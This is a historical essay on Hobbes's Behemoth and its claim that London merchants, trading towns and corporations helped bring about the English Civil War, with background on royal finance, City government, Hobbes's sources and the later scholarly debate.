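# Hobbes's Behemoth on London merchants and trading corporations as causes of the English Civil War

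## Hobbes, his history of the war, and the City of London

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the English philosopher best known for *Leviathan* (1651), wrote *Behemoth*, a history of the English Civil Wars in dialogue form, about 1668. Near the beginning, he lists the people who, in his view, had corrupted the English against their king, Charles I. The list starts with clergymen and religious sects, and later includes the City of London and the other large trading towns. Historians still disagree about what London's merchants did in the crisis and why, and about whether giving Parliament money gave Londoners any say in how Parliament used it.

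The charge rests on Hobbes's theory that every state needs a sovereign, meaning one person or assembly with the final right to make law, raise money and command soldiers. He thought that two bodies claiming those rights would eventually fight over them. Charles and his parliaments quarrelled over all three rights between 1628 and 1642.

### The quarrel, 1628 to August 1642

Parliament met only when the king summoned it, usually because he needed money, and he sent it home when he chose. By 1628 Charles was at war with Spain and France. He had paid for the fighting partly with a forced loan and had jailed men who refused to lend. In return for granting him taxes, Parliament that year made him accept the Petition of Right, which declared that he could not levy taxes or loans without Parliament's consent, or imprison people without giving a cause.

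The two sides then fell out over customs duties. Earlier parliaments had granted each new king the main duties, called tonnage and poundage, for life. The Commons had offered them to Charles for only one year, but he went on collecting them. In March 1629 a group of members held the Speaker down in his chair while the House condemned anyone who paid the duties. Charles dissolved Parliament and ruled without one for eleven years.

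Scotland put an end to that. Charles was king there too, and in 1637 he ordered the Scottish church to use a new prayer book close to the English one. Much of Scotland swore to resist. The army he raised in 1639 achieved nothing, and in April 1640 he called a Parliament to pay for another. Its members wanted their grievances heard first, so he dissolved it after three weeks. In August the Scots invaded, occupied Newcastle and made Charles promise to pay for their army's keep until the two sides settled. He could not raise the money alone, so the Parliament he called that November, the Long Parliament, had a protection that earlier ones had lacked, because he could not pay the Scots if he dissolved it.

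Within a year the Long Parliament had the king's chief minister, the Earl of Strafford, executed and outlawed the levies of the 1630s. In May 1641 it obtained an act that forbade the king to dissolve it without its consent. The stated reason was that the armies in the north needed money quickly, only loans could supply it in time, and lenders would not come forward while they feared that Parliament might be dissolved.

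In October 1641 Catholics in Ireland rose in rebellion. King and Parliament agreed that England must send an army, but neither trusted the other with it. The Commons passed the Grand Remonstrance, a long indictment of the reign, by eleven votes. On 4 January 1642 Charles entered the Commons with armed men to arrest five members, but they had already escaped into the City. The next day he went to the City's Guildhall to demand them but failed to get them, and within a week he had left London.

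The remaining contest was for soldiers. In March Parliament took command of the militia, the counties' part-time troops, by an ordinance passed without the king's agreement. In April Sir John Hotham, who held Hull and its store of arms for Parliament, shut the gates against the king. In June Parliament issued the Propositions, an appeal for money, plate and horses that it promised to repay with interest. In August Charles opened the war by raising his standard at Nottingham. During these months his opponents also took over the government of the City.

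### The City, the guilds and the trading companies

Around 1640, London had roughly 350,000 to 400,000 people, in a country of about five million. No other English town was a tenth of its size. Perhaps two-thirds or more of England's foreign trade went through its port.

The City was a self-governing corporation that covered only part of London. More than half of London's people lived outside its old boundaries and beyond its authority, in Westminster, across the river and in the eastern suburbs. A lord mayor headed the City for one year at a time, alongside twenty-six aldermen, one for each ward, or district. Aldermen had to be rich and normally served for life. Common Council, a larger assembly of more than two hundred men elected every year by the wards, voted money and petitions. The lord mayor decided when it met and presided over it, and before the crisis the aldermen could block its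 decisions. The City also had its own militia, the trained bands, with some 6,000 men close to the king's residence.

A man entered this system by joining a livery company, one of dozens of guilds such as the Mercers, Grocers and Drapers. Membership made him a freeman of the City, with the right to keep a shop and vote in his ward. By this time, a man's company often had little to do with how he earned his living. The senior members of all the guilds, the liverymen, met as Common Hall, which put forward candidates for lord mayor and elected the City's members of Parliament.

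Trading companies had no place in the City's constitution. Each was a body of merchants whose royal charter gave it a monopoly on some branch of overseas trade. The Levant Company held the trade with Turkey and the eastern Mediterranean, and the East India Company held the trade with Asia. Members of a "regulated" company each traded with their own money under common rules, while members of a joint-stock company pooled their capital and traded as one firm. The king could try to take back what he had granted by charter, so these merchants had a reason to stay on good terms with him that ordinary shopkeepers did not have.

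But the same people belonged to all these bodies. A rich merchant might belong to the Drapers, trade with Turkey through the Levant Company and sit as an alderman. Bauer (2024), in *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company*, follows the historian Robert Brenner in describing a merchant elite that held many of the highest City offices and owed its power to its connection with the Crown. These men bought monopolies from the king, collected his taxes and lent him money in exchange for offices and privileges.

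### How the king raised money

Kings needed that help because their own income was poor and awkward to collect. The regular parliamentary tax was the subsidy, a direct tax on property and income. Local gentlemen assessed their neighbours leniently, so by 1628 one subsidy brought in only about £55,000, well under half its yield in the middle of Elizabeth I's reign. After 1629 there was no Parliament to grant subsidies.

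Customs were Charles's largest single source of revenue, but he did not collect most of them himself. He leased the right to syndicates of merchants, the customs farmers, who paid a fixed rent and kept whatever they collected above it. This suited Charles, who had no bank to borrow from. He knew what he would get each year, and the farmers advanced him the rent at interest when he asked for it early. Some of London's richest men had therefore lent large sums on the security of duties that the House of Commons considered illegal.

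Ship money was the major new levy of the 1630s. By custom the king could call on ports to provide ships in an emergency. In 1634 Charles asked the coast for money instead, and he then asked the whole country for about £200,000 every year. Most people paid at first. John Hampden, a Buckinghamshire landowner, refused and took the matter to court, where he lost in 1638 by seven judges to five. By 1640 collection had largely collapsed.

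Charles's remaining option was to borrow. The City had lent to the Crown as a corporation, raising the money from its own citizens, and had come to regret it. In 1628 it had to take royal estates and sell them to recover debts that Charles and his father had not repaid. After that, the king borrowed mostly from the customs farmers, but an army to fight the Scots cost far more than they could advance.

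### *Behemoth* and its text

Behemoth consists of four dialogues between two speakers, A and B. A is old enough to have seen the war, and B asks him to explain it. Hobbes described the plan of the book in a dedication to Lord Arlington, one of Charles II's secretaries of state. The first dialogue contains the "seed" of the war, which he identified as certain opinions in religion and politics. The second follows its growth through the declarations that king and Parliament published against each other, and the last two are a short summary of the war itself.

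Hobbes wanted to publish *Behemoth* but could not. In June 1679 he told his publisher, William Crooke, that he had shown it to Charles II, who "flatly refused to have it published". *The Audiences of Behemoth and the Politics of Conversation* (Vaughan, 2003) prints that letter and one from 1673, in which Hobbes's friend John Aubrey told John Locke that the king had read the book and liked it extremely but dared not license it for fear of offending the bishops. Manuscript copies circulated, and in 1679, during a fierce dispute over whether Charles's Catholic brother should inherit the throne, someone printed the book without permission. It went through five editions in just over a year and drew one direct reply, John Whitehall's *Behemoth Arraigned*. Whitehall's subtitle promised a vindication of property, so at least one early reader thought the book was about ownership. Hobbes died in December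 1679, and Crooke published his own edition in 1682.

None of these printings is good. The best text is a manuscript at St John's College, Oxford, which Hobbes's secretary James Wheldon wrote out and Hobbes corrected. Hobbes used a secretary because he had suffered from a worsening palsy in his hands since before 1650, according to *Thomas Hobbes* in the Catalogue of English Literary Manuscripts (CELM). The German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies used the Oxford manuscript for the first modern critical edition, which he published in 1889 alongside an edition of Hobbes's *The Elements of Law*. Most scholars have quoted *Behemoth* from Tönnies, although he modernised the spelling and, as Vaughan complains, made copying errors that two later reprints left uncorrected. Paul Seaward's edition for the Clarendon Press, *Behemoth, or, The Long Parliament* (2010), replaced Tönnies's edition.

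The date of about 1668 is slightly uncertain. In April 1668 a French correspondent thanked Hobbes for a letter written nearly two years earlier, and mentioned an "epitome" of England's troubles that he hoped to read. On this evidence, Seaward (2003) suggests in *'Chief of the Ways of God'* that Hobbes had a plain narrative by 1666 and added the argumentative parts in 1668, when he was answering an attack by the late Archbishop Bramhall. Seaward reads the title *Behemoth* as a joke at the expense of the Church of England, and thinks the point of the book is that the Church's clergy were as dangerous to the king as the Presbyterians had been. He presents the two-stage composition as speculation. His case about the clergy is stronger, because Hobbes discusses them at length in the opening dialogue. If he is right, merchants were a secondary concern for Hobbes, and it would be a mistake to expect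 a detailed account of what they did.

### What Hobbes saw and what he copied

B asks A for an account of things A "then saw", but Hobbes himself had seen rather little. He was travelling on the Continent with a pupil from 1634 to 1637, according to Oakeshott's *Introduction to Leviathan*, and so missed the years in which Charles introduced ship money and extended it across the country. He was in England for the Scottish crisis, but left for Paris late in 1640, soon after the Long Parliament met, because he had been circulating a defence of absolute sovereignty in manuscript and feared Parliament might punish him for it. He did not return until the winter of 1651 to 1652.

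Hobbes was abroad when the king came to the Guildhall for the five members and when the City's government changed hands. He was also abroad for the Propositions, all the fighting in England, and the trial and execution of Charles in January 1649. He lived in England through most of the 1650s and the return of the monarchy in 1660, so he could draw on his own memory for those years.

For the rest he used books. Seaward compared *Behemoth* with its sources and found that, from the Grand Remonstrance to the outbreak of war, Hobbes worked through a single collection of official papers published by Edward Husbands, summarising and commenting as he went. From the raising of the standard to the end, he mostly abridged James Heath's *Brief Chronicle*, keeping many of Heath's words. The *Chronicle* was a royalist history from the early 1660s, apparently compiled largely from newsbooks, the newspapers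 of the day. Hobbes and Heath are therefore often not independent sources for events in wartime London.

The changes Hobbes made to Heath's account are more revealing than what he kept, and some of them concern the City. In describing the fighting at Brentford, just west of London, in November 1642, Heath treated Parliament's preparations separately from the alarm in London, where the shops were shut and the regiments called out. Hobbes combined the two, so that the whole mobilisation looks like fright. When the City gave way to Parliament's own army in 1647, Heath remarked that the wealthier citizens had flinched to save their money bags. Hobbes expanded this into a general attack on men who grow rich by trade. He seems to have had no new information about London in either case; he altered Heath's facts to fit his own opinion.

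Hobbes could also misrepresent his sources. Late in the second dialogue, A sets out some startling principles as Parliament's own, and B remarks that this is at least plain dealing. The principles come from one of the king's published answers, in which its drafter, Edward Hyde (later Earl of Clarendon), sarcastically restated what Parliament must believe. Seaward calls Hobbes either disingenuous or cavalier with his sources at such points. *Behemoth*'s account of what Parliament claimed in 1642 therefore needs to be checked against the original papers.

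Hobbes also gets some plain facts wrong. He says Charles went to Edinburgh after the first Scottish war, a journey the king considered but did not make, as Heath correctly reported. Vaughan notes that when Hobbes published his translation of Thucydides in 1629, he praised the historian for laying out events and leaving readers to find the causes themselves, whereas *Behemoth* is almost entirely about causes. Vaughan concludes that Hobbes meant the dialogue to teach political duty, and that readers who take it simply as a history misjudge it. That seems fair to Hobbes, but it doesn't make his account of the war more reliable.

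In a few places Hobbes knew something that Heath did not. He rated the Earl of Newcastle's hold on the north in late 1642 much higher than Heath had, and he gave details about the execution of a spy at the exiled royal court that he probably got from someone in a position to know. Newcastle was a Cavendish, from the family Hobbes served for most of his life. Where Hobbes's private information can be traced, it came from royalist noblemen and their friends, and Seaward identifies nothing comparable from inside the City.

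### Hobbes in the Virginia and Bermuda companies

Hobbes did, however, have first-hand experience of trading companies, dating from twenty years before the war. Noel Malcolm's *Hobbes, Sandys, and the Virginia Company* (1981) documents this from the company's court books, the records of its shareholders' meetings. On 19 June 1622 William Cavendish, Hobbes's former pupil and by then his employer, transferred to him one share of land in Virginia. Between then and June 1624, when the company was close to its end, Malcolm counted Hobbes at thirty-seven meetings of the Virginia Company and its sister, the Somers Islands or Bermuda Company. Some meetings served both companies and are counted twice, so Hobbes attended on about thirty separate occasions. Malcolm saw him as a dependant of Cavendish who did some drafting and attended to support his patron's side. He doubted that the experience much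 influenced Hobbes's philosophy.

Bauer thinks this understates Hobbes's involvement. Bauer shows from several documents that Cavendish was governor of the Bermuda Company by June 1622, perhaps from 1621. Hobbes was thus secretary to the head of a working company, which Malcolm and others had treated as a minor offshoot. He was also a shareholder in both companies, and the record of a joint meeting in February 1623 has his name on both attendance lists. The lists are incomplete. They put noblemen first and regularly close with a phrase such as "with divers others", and they sometimes omit men who spoke at the meeting. Cavendish attended fifty-one courts in the same two years, and Bauer supposes that Hobbes was often there unrecorded.

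Bauer's best evidence is a job that the Bermuda Company gave Hobbes on 17 March 1623, after a shareholder had let his planter sell tobacco to anyone he liked. Malcolm had read the task as drafting replies to colonists' complaints, but the company's finances suggest that more was at stake. A share cost £12 10s. and carried fifty acres, but sending six equipped colonists to work the land until it became profitable cost about £115. Many shareholders could not afford that, so the company advanced the money and took the crop until the debt was cleared. If planters could sell elsewhere, the company would not get its money back. The shareholder's case was the only matter raised that day for which the company set up a commission, whose two members were the deputy governor, John Ferrar, and Hobbes.

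Other parts of the argument are less well supported. Bauer believes that Hobbes had already served on a committee about unregistered passengers to Virginia in the autumn of 1622, because his name first appears on the lists when that committee reported. The names of its members do not survive, and Bauer admits to relying on indications where there is no material proof. The suggestion that Hobbes kept the meetings in touch with Cavendish in May 1623, when the Crown had put Cavendish under house arrest, also lacks material proof. From then on, the records list Hobbes at eleven of twenty-three courts and Cavendish at nine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Hobbes attended only as Cavendish's servant.

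Hobbes learned about trading companies from one side of a feud. Cavendish belonged to the party of Sir Edwin Sandys, a leading critic of the Crown in the Commons. The party drew its support from landowners, manufacturers and the smaller ports. Its opponents were the big London merchants, led by Sir Thomas Smythe, governor of the East India Company. Sandys had taken control of the Virginia Company from Smythe in 1619. While Hobbes was a member, Cavendish was negotiating with the Crown for the sole right to import tobacco, which his party maintained would not be a monopoly because anyone could buy a share. The party lost, and in 1624 the Crown forced the Virginia Company into liquidation and Smythe returned as governor of the Bermuda Company. Bauer finds traces of the feud in *Leviathan*, where Hobbes still classed regulated companies, the kind the City's merchants preferred, as monopolies.

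This experience makes Hobbes a better-informed critic of merchants than most philosophers, and probably a less impartial one. It does little to support his charge that they were disloyal. The City merchants he had watched in the 1620s were the king's financiers and allies, and those who quarrelled with the Crown were on his own patron's side. If he came to believe that the City had helped turn the people against Charles, the belief came from his last years before leaving for Paris, or from what he read and heard afterwards.

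## What Hobbes says about merchants, great towns and private wealth

Hobbes's case against merchants is scattered across half a dozen short passages of *Behemoth*, most of them in the first and third dialogues.

In the opening pages of Behemoth, B cannot see how Charles failed, since the counties had enough trained soldiers to make an army of 60,000. A says that those soldiers would not obey him. When B answers that there must have been loyal men to raise instead, A replies that the king might have had enough soldiers if he had had money, because few of the common people cared about either cause and most "would have taken any side for pay or plunder". But the treasury was very low. The king's enemies promised to ease the people's taxes, and they had "the command of the purses" of London, of most other cities and corporate towns, and of many private persons (p. 2 of Tönnies's edition). A corporate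 town governed itself under a royal charter, as the City of London did.

B then asks who had corrupted the people, and A names seven sorts (pp. 2 to 4). The first four are the Presbyterian ministers, the Catholics, the Protestant sects, and gentlemen who had learned from Greek and Roman books to call monarchy tyranny. London and the other "great towns of trade" are fifth. They admired the prosperity of the Low Countries after the revolt from the king of Spain, and "were inclined to think" that a similar change of government would make them prosper too. The sixth sort are men who had wasted their fortunes or could find no honest work, and who hoped to live by a war. The last are the people in general, who did not know their duty.

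The list mentions the trading towns only in that sentence about the Dutch, but two other entries bear on them. One concerns the men without work, who mostly served whichever side had the most money, so London's money could hire them as soldiers. The other concerns the people in general. A says that each man thought himself so fully master of his goods that nobody could take any of his property for the common safety without his consent, and that people thought the fittest man for Parliament was the one most opposed to granting subsidies. Hobbes thus attributes to almost everyone in England the view of property that he later holds against merchants.

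Hobbes links tradesmen to religion through the Presbyterian preachers who gave sermons in market towns on working days. A complains that they hardly ever attacked the "lucrative vices" of tradesmen and craftsmen, such as lying and cheating (p. 25). They were severe on lust and swearing, so their hearers concluded that little else was a sin. This was a great relief to the townspeople and profitable for the preachers. B objects that many of them preached against oppression. A admits that he had forgotten this, but says they preached it to common people, who easily believed themselves oppressed and never thought of themselves as oppressors. Hobbes claims that merchants and preachers suited each other, but not that the merchants hired the preachers.

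In the third dialogue's discussion of tax, A says that electors choose, as nearly as they can, the men "most repugnant to the giving of subsidies" (p. 121). The book's fullest attack on merchants follows soon after. A argues that the great capital cities are bound to side with rebels who complain of grievances, because grievances are only taxes. Citizens, by which he means merchants, are "naturally mortal enemies" to taxes, since their only glory is "to grow excessively rich by the wisdom of buying and selling" (p. 126). B gives the usual defence, that merchants do the commonwealth more good than any other calling because they give work to the poor. A replies that they make the poor sell their labour at prices the merchants set, and that most of these people would live better in Bridewell, London's house of correction, than by spinning and weaving for them. He adds that merchants are usually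 the first to encourage a rebellion, because they trust in their own strength, and the first to repent, when the men who command that strength have deceived them. The City's conduct after 1646 tests that last claim.

Hobbes added the remaining passage to Heath's account of the City's surrender to the army in 1647. Most men who have grown rich by trade, A says, look only at their present profit, and the thought of plunder stuns them. If they had understood how far obedience to their lawful sovereign protects wealth, they would never have sided with Parliament, and nobody would have needed to arm (p. 142).

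This is Hobbes's best argument about merchants, and it doesn't depend on disliking them. Elsewhere A calls it prudent for private men to enrich themselves "justly and moderately". He condemns keeping back the part of one's wealth that the law requires, and blames this on ignorance of what one's own defence costs. Slomp (2003), in *Hobbes's Behemoth on Ambition, Greed, and Fear*, concludes from such passages that Hobbes did not think greed alone could have caused the war. Greed did harm because people did not know what taxes were for. A merchant who understood his own interest would have seen that trade needs peace, and that peace needs a sovereign with a paid army. On this view, the men who refused to pay for a king's army risked their whole fortunes to save a small part of them.

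### Imitators, tax resisters and financiers

Hobbes accuses merchants of wanting to copy a foreign government, resisting taxes, and funding the rebellion. He moves between these accusations without warning, although someone could be guilty of one without the others.

The charge of imitation is about what Londoners believed. To support it, Hobbes would need to cite merchants who had said or written that England should be governed like the Dutch republic, and he cites none. He had made a similar claim seventeen years earlier in *Leviathan*, where he wrote that he did not doubt "many men" had been content to see the troubles in England "out of an imitation of the Low Countries", because they supposed that a change of government was all they needed to grow rich. He did not say that these men were merchants or Londoners, and being content to see the troubles is a much weaker charge than corrupting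 the people. By 1668 he had attached the idea to London and the trading towns, but he does not explain in *Behemoth* what he had learned in between.

Hobbes's own narrative also weakens his charge that London merchants wanted a Dutch-style government. In the second dialogue, A says that the most seditious members of both Houses meant to cast off monarchy in 1641 but had not "wit enough to set up any other government in its place", and so left it to the chance of war. People with a Dutch model in mind would have had a government to propose. The Dutch also paid some of the heaviest taxes in Europe, so a London merchant who hoped for both Dutch government and lower taxes would have been mistaken.

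Resistance to taxes is much easier to believe, since most people dislike paying them. But Hobbes's examples do little to single out merchants. He ridicules a member of Parliament with £500 a year for fighting ship money in court when the king had charged him twenty shillings, one five-hundredth of his income. This was Hampden, a landowner. Hobbes says much less about customs duties, which fell specifically on merchants. In the first dialogue he mentions tonnage and poundage only to say that Charles lost them by granting the Petition of Right, although Charles went on collecting them.

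Hobbes also noticed that people who had objected to the king's taxes paid Parliament's, which is a harder problem. B asks what the people said when Parliament had gained power and began levying money for its own use. A replies that they called it legal and said they had to pay, because Parliament had consented. B marvels that a multitude is easier to fool than any one man in it, especially about his purse. Another explanation is that people objected to paying without consent much more than they objected to paying, as the king's opponents had been saying since 1628. Hobbes doesn't argue against this explanation, but assumes that the difference between a king's tax and a Parliament's tax was a trick with words.

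The charge that merchants' money paid for the rebellion is the most important of the three. Hobbes blamed merchants for the war, but he did not think they ran it. He worded the charge carefully, writing that the king's enemies commanded the purses of London, and on p. 126 other men again command the merchants' strength and deceive them. Slomp's survey of the people who Hobbes thought wanted to rule covers the clergy, members of Parliament, the highly educated, army commanders and the nobility. Merchants are not among them, because Hobbes thought buying and selling absorbed them completely.

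Adam Smith later criticised Hobbes on this subject in the only passage of *The Wealth of Nations* that names him, which Taylor quotes in *Thomas Hobbes, Political Economist* (2010). Smith repeats Hobbes's maxim that wealth is power, but objects that a man who gets a great fortune does not necessarily get any political power, civil or military, with it. The merchants of *Behemoth* illustrate Smith's point well, because they have the money but other people decide what it is for.

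It is also odd that merchants who would not give the king a subsidy are supposed to have financed a war that cost far more. Hobbes explains this by saying that the rebels promised relief from taxes and that the merchants were too short-sighted to see through the promise. That could be true, but it needs evidence about who paid, when, and whether they had a choice.

### The causal argument

Put in order, Hobbes's argument about money runs as follows:

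1. Most ordinary men would fight for whoever paid them.
2. Charles had little money, and Parliament would not give him enough to keep up his power.
3. His enemies could draw on the wealth of London and the other towns.
4. They could do so because townspeople hated taxes, expected to gain from a change of government, and heard nothing in church to trouble their consciences.
5. His enemies could therefore raise an army, and he could not raise one strong enough to stop them.

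From this comes the counterfactual on p. 2, that a king with money would have had soldiers enough.

The second step is sound, as the two parliaments of 1640 show. The third is a financial claim that historians can test against surviving records, but Hobbes gives no figures, lenders' names or loan dates. The fourth step is almost entirely assertion. Hobbes describes what many thousands of people were thinking, although elsewhere he has A say "we cannot safely judge of men's intentions" (p. 72).

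Hobbes has some support for the first step, though he introduces it with "I think". A points out that when popes stirred up rebellions against King John of England and Henry IV of France, the kings had the larger following. He says that kings always will if they have money, since few people's consciences are too tender to take it when they need it. In the third dialogue he says that the best of the king's own soldiers hoped for a share of the rebels' estates (p. 115), and that many in the army under Cromwell wanted only plunder and land (p. 136). But he also says that Parliament's soldiers had spite, which was more useful in battle than courage and experience together (p. 110). A better offer from the king might not have moved men who fought out of spite.

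Hobbes's account of the two Scottish wars casts doubt on the fifth step. In 1639, he says, Charles raised a "sufficient" army with the help of loyal nobles and gentlemen. They contributed again in 1640, after Parliament had given him nothing, and that army was "very sufficient". Charles therefore had an army twice in two years despite lacking money, but neither did him any good. The first war ended in a treaty, which Hobbes attributes to the king's wish not to destroy his own subjects. In the second, the Scots easily beat the party sent to stop them at the Tyne.

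The argument can still hold if it is about keeping an army, which costs much more than raising one. After the defeat of 1640, Charles had to pay his own troops until Parliament agreed to disband them, and B observes that both armies were in effect living at the king's expense while a hostile Parliament decided the dispute. With a full treasury, Charles could have kept his soldiers together and put off calling Parliament. This narrower claim is more plausible than the one on p. 2.

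The remedy Hobbes gives at the end of the first dialogue shows what he thought the money would have done. A says the country would be cured if one king had both Henry VII's skill in filling his coffers without much noise from the people and Henry VIII's early severity, though the severity is no use without the coffers (p. 57). B remarks that this sounds like advice to leave the king's opponents alone until he can afford an army, and then destroy them. A professes shock. He wants the king to have enough ready money to raise an army against any rebellion, so that his enemies lose hope and do not dare to interfere while he reforms the universities. On this account, money mainly deters rebellion, which gives the king time to have people taught obedience.

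Even so, B doubts that an army can secure obedience. If people do not know their duty, he asks, what will force the soldiers to obey? The trained bands were an army, and so were the janissaries, the Ottoman household troops who killed their own sultan, Osman. A said earlier that the power of the mighty has no foundation except "the opinion and belief of the people". If that is right, a paid army is only as reliable as its soldiers' opinions, and money cannot be the whole explanation.

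The counterfactual is also somewhat circular. Charles was poor largely because his subjects denied that he could tax them without consent. For him to have had a full treasury in 1640, either they must have accepted his right to their money, which would have removed the quarrel, or he must have found the money elsewhere. Hobbes's only suggestion is thrift like Henry VII's, and he does not say whether thrift could have paid for a seventeenth-century war.

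### Towns, corporations and private treasure in *Leviathan*

Hobbes had worked out most of the theory behind these passages by 1651. Chapter 29 of *Leviathan* is about what weakens or dissolves a state, and he compares many of these causes to diseases of the body. The most dangerous include false doctrines, such as the belief that the sovereign has no right to a subject's property, and the imitation of neighbouring governments. He discusses money, monopolies and great towns afterwards, among weaknesses he calls "not so great".

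Hobbes compares the difficulty of raising money, especially when war is near, to an ague, a fever with fits of shivering. He blames it on the opinion that subjects' property rights hold against the sovereign as well as against each other. A sovereign who sees danger coming finds that his people will not pay. He manages with less for as long as he can, then uses "stratagems of law to obtain little sums", and in the end must take what he needs by force or perish. Hobbes names no king here, but the description fits Charles in the 1630s well, with ship money as the stratagem of law.

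Hobbes diagnoses London in a single clause, where he writes that a state is in danger from "the immoderate greatness of a town" that can supply the men and money for a great army from within its own limits. This is a better argument than anything in *Behemoth* on the subject, because it does not depend on a theory of what merchants want. A town of that size is dangerous even if it is loyal today, since whoever gains control of it has an army and the means to pay for it. Hobbes does not say how large is too large, or what a sovereign should do about a town that is already too large.

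In the same sentence Hobbes complains of the great number of corporations, which he compares to "many lesser Commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and to worms in a man's entrails. A corporation here is any body with its own legal existence, which includes chartered towns and can include guilds and trading companies. Hobbes gives no further reason for the comparison, but presumably he was thinking of their separate officers, rules and funds, which could give members someone besides the sovereign to obey.

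Hobbes compares concentrated private wealth to pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs. It occurs when the state's treasure leaves its proper course and too much of it collects in a few private hands, through monopolies or "farms of the public revenues" such as the customs farmers held. This is the closest Hobbes came to a theory of private wealth as a political danger, but it does not match his later account. In the England of 1640, the description best fits the customs farmers and the great monopoly merchants, who were the king's creditors. If their wealth weakened Charles, it did so by making him depend on them, so they are not the obvious people to accuse of funding a rebellion against him.

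In the first dialogue of *Behemoth*, and in the second as far as the Grand Remonstrance, Hobbes does not accuse any trading company by name or mention the customs farmers, though one would expect him to. A's list of the ways of raising money that Parliament attacked in April 1640 includes ship money, fines for refusing knighthood and "such other vails" (perquisites of the Crown), but not monopolies. The first dialogue mentions a monopoly only as a joke, when B hears that the Pope claimed to judge all marriages and calls it "a monopoly of women". The later attacks, on pp. 121, 126 and 142, are on electors, merchants and rich subjects in general.

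Hobbes spent years in the Virginia and Bermuda companies, so ignorance cannot explain why he omits trading companies. He may have thought that they played no part. A town also suited his argument better than a body of merchants who shared a charter, because it had a militia, a government and many people to tax. The corporation he blames for the war is the City, a local government, so anyone who wants to use *Behemoth* against business corporations has to extend his argument to include them.

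### Whitehall and the defence of property

Whitehall's reply to *Behemoth*, his second book against Hobbes, took up the question of property. His first, *The Leviathan found out* (1679), had attacked the parts of *Leviathan* that an earlier critic, the Earl of Clarendon, had passed over. The reply, *Behemoth arraign'd* (1680), runs to ninety-two pages, and its title calls Hobbes's dialogue on the civil war a "fanatical pamphlet". The word was pointed, because royalists commonly used "fanatic" for the religious radicals whom Hobbes himself blamed for the war.

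Hobbes held that a man's goods are his against every other subject but not against the sovereign, who gave him the right to them. In *Behemoth* he therefore has to explain away Magna Carta, which said in 1215 that the king could not take a man's goods except by the law of the land. A, one of the dialogue's two speakers, claims that the charter never exempted anyone from paying the state, but protected people from private enemies who had obtained royal warrants by trickery. Taylor points out that Hobbes left a subject with no remedy if the sovereign seized his property unfairly, and that this contradicted a tradition of English law as old as the charter.

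The objection especially weakens the argument on p. 142. Obedience protects a merchant's wealth only if the sovereign leaves most of it alone. After the forced loan and the Crown's unpaid debts to the City, Londoners had reason to doubt that Charles would. A merchant who remembered this might support limits on the king to protect his fortune in the long term. Hobbes calls such men blind to everything except present profit, but he never considers that they might have seen the sovereign as a threat to their wealth.

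Hobbes gave an answer of sorts in chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that taxes are only the wages of those who "hold the public sword" to defend private men in their trades. A rich man owes more than a poor one because he owes for the protection of the people who work for him as well as his own. Hobbes thought it fairest to tax what people consumed, so that a thrifty man did not pay more than an idle spendthrift. He also believed that any right to refuse the sovereign made defence impossible, which would leave everyone's property worthless.

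Hobbes and his opponents disagree mainly about whether a government that must ask for money can get enough of it. Hobbes was sure it could not, and his evidence is the parliaments of Charles's reign. His opponents could reply that, as Hobbes himself reports, people paid Parliament because they thought it had the right to ask.

### Whether Hobbes spoke for a market society

Twentieth-century scholars argued over whether Hobbes sided with the merchants. Taylor's survey traces the argument to the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who wrote in 1936 that Hobbes's ideals were those of the bourgeoisie, the propertied middle class. Strauss knew about Hobbes's attacks on merchants, but thought he was condemning their conduct, above all their greed and sedition, and not the class itself.

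The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson went further in *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962). He argued that the competitive, grasping people in Hobbes's state of nature, his picture of life without government, were really the people of a market society, where labour is sold like any other good. His favourite evidence was a passage of *Leviathan* that defines a man's worth as his price, or what someone would give for the use of his power, and says that the buyer, not the seller, sets this price. In Macpherson's view, Hobbes wanted a strong state because he saw that such a society would otherwise collapse. Macpherson also thought that Hobbes denied subjects an absolute right to their property because Hobbes saw the new belief in that right as the main cause of the Civil War.

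The historian Keith Thomas replied in 1965. In Taylor's account, Thomas found Hobbes "fundamentally ambivalent" about economic matters and called him a transitional figure, a milder conclusion than the claim, sometimes attributed to Thomas, that Hobbes despised commercial society. Thomas thought the remarks about worth and price were too short and isolated to support Macpherson's theory. In Hobbes's state, the sovereign decides people's rank and honour, and the state looks after those who cannot support themselves, which limits the market. Thomas considered Hobbes's hostility to monopolies far ahead of its time, but not essential to his political theory.

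Economists disagreed about Macpherson's argument. William Letwin thought that all three of Macpherson's main claims were mistaken and that Hobbes had said almost nothing about economics. Jacob Viner disagreed with Macpherson on two points and accepted most of the rest.

The exchange about the poor on p. 126 of *Behemoth* gives some support to both Macpherson and Thomas. Hobbes describes labour there as something people sell at a price the buyer sets, which is how Macpherson said he understood it. He had stated this in *Leviathan* as a plain fact about how people value one another, but in *Behemoth* he makes it a complaint. He answers a compliment to merchants by saying that they pay the poor so badly that a house of correction would be an improvement. This favours Thomas, because it is hard to reconcile with the view of Hobbes as a spokesman for employers.

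But Hobbes did not oppose trade. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he tells the sovereign to encourage navigation, fishing and every kind of manufacture, and to put the able-bodied poor to work in these industries. Strauss's distinction between the class and its conduct seems to fit the texts best. Hobbes wanted people to be industrious, grow moderately rich, pay their taxes and leave government to the sovereign.

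## The view that merchants helped drive the revolution

Other royalists also blamed the towns. Clarendon wrote in his *History of the Rebellion* that the "great towns and corporations" had a "natural malignity", or ill will, towards the king, and that "factious lecturers" (preachers whom townspeople paid to give extra sermons) and Parliament's agents had made it worse. He and Hobbes both thought London was decisive. Downs (2015), in *Mobilizing the Metropolis*, points out that Clarendon looked back to Edward IV, who had recovered the kingdom in the fifteenth century by recovering London, and that Hobbes thought Parliament could never have made the war without the City.

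Hobbes probably did not get the idea from Clarendon, whose *History*, written during two exiles in 1646–8 and 1668–70, was not published until 1702–4. Clarendon also had his own reason for blaming the towns. He had drafted some of the king's answers to Parliament, and if townspeople were disloyal by nature, better answers would not have won them over. He gives the towns a more passive part than Hobbes does, as places that preachers and agents corrupted.

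By 1643 royalists were already using the charge as propaganda. The full title of *A Letter from Mercurius Civicus to Mercurius Rusticus*, an anonymous 1643 pamphlet, blames the rebellion's beginning and its "obstinate pursuance" principally on London. The writer claims that Parliament's leaders would long since have begged for pardon if the City had not promised them more men and money. According to the East Carolina University library catalogue, the contemporary collector George Thomason marked his copy "Oxon", which suggests that the pamphlet came from Oxford, the king's wartime capital.

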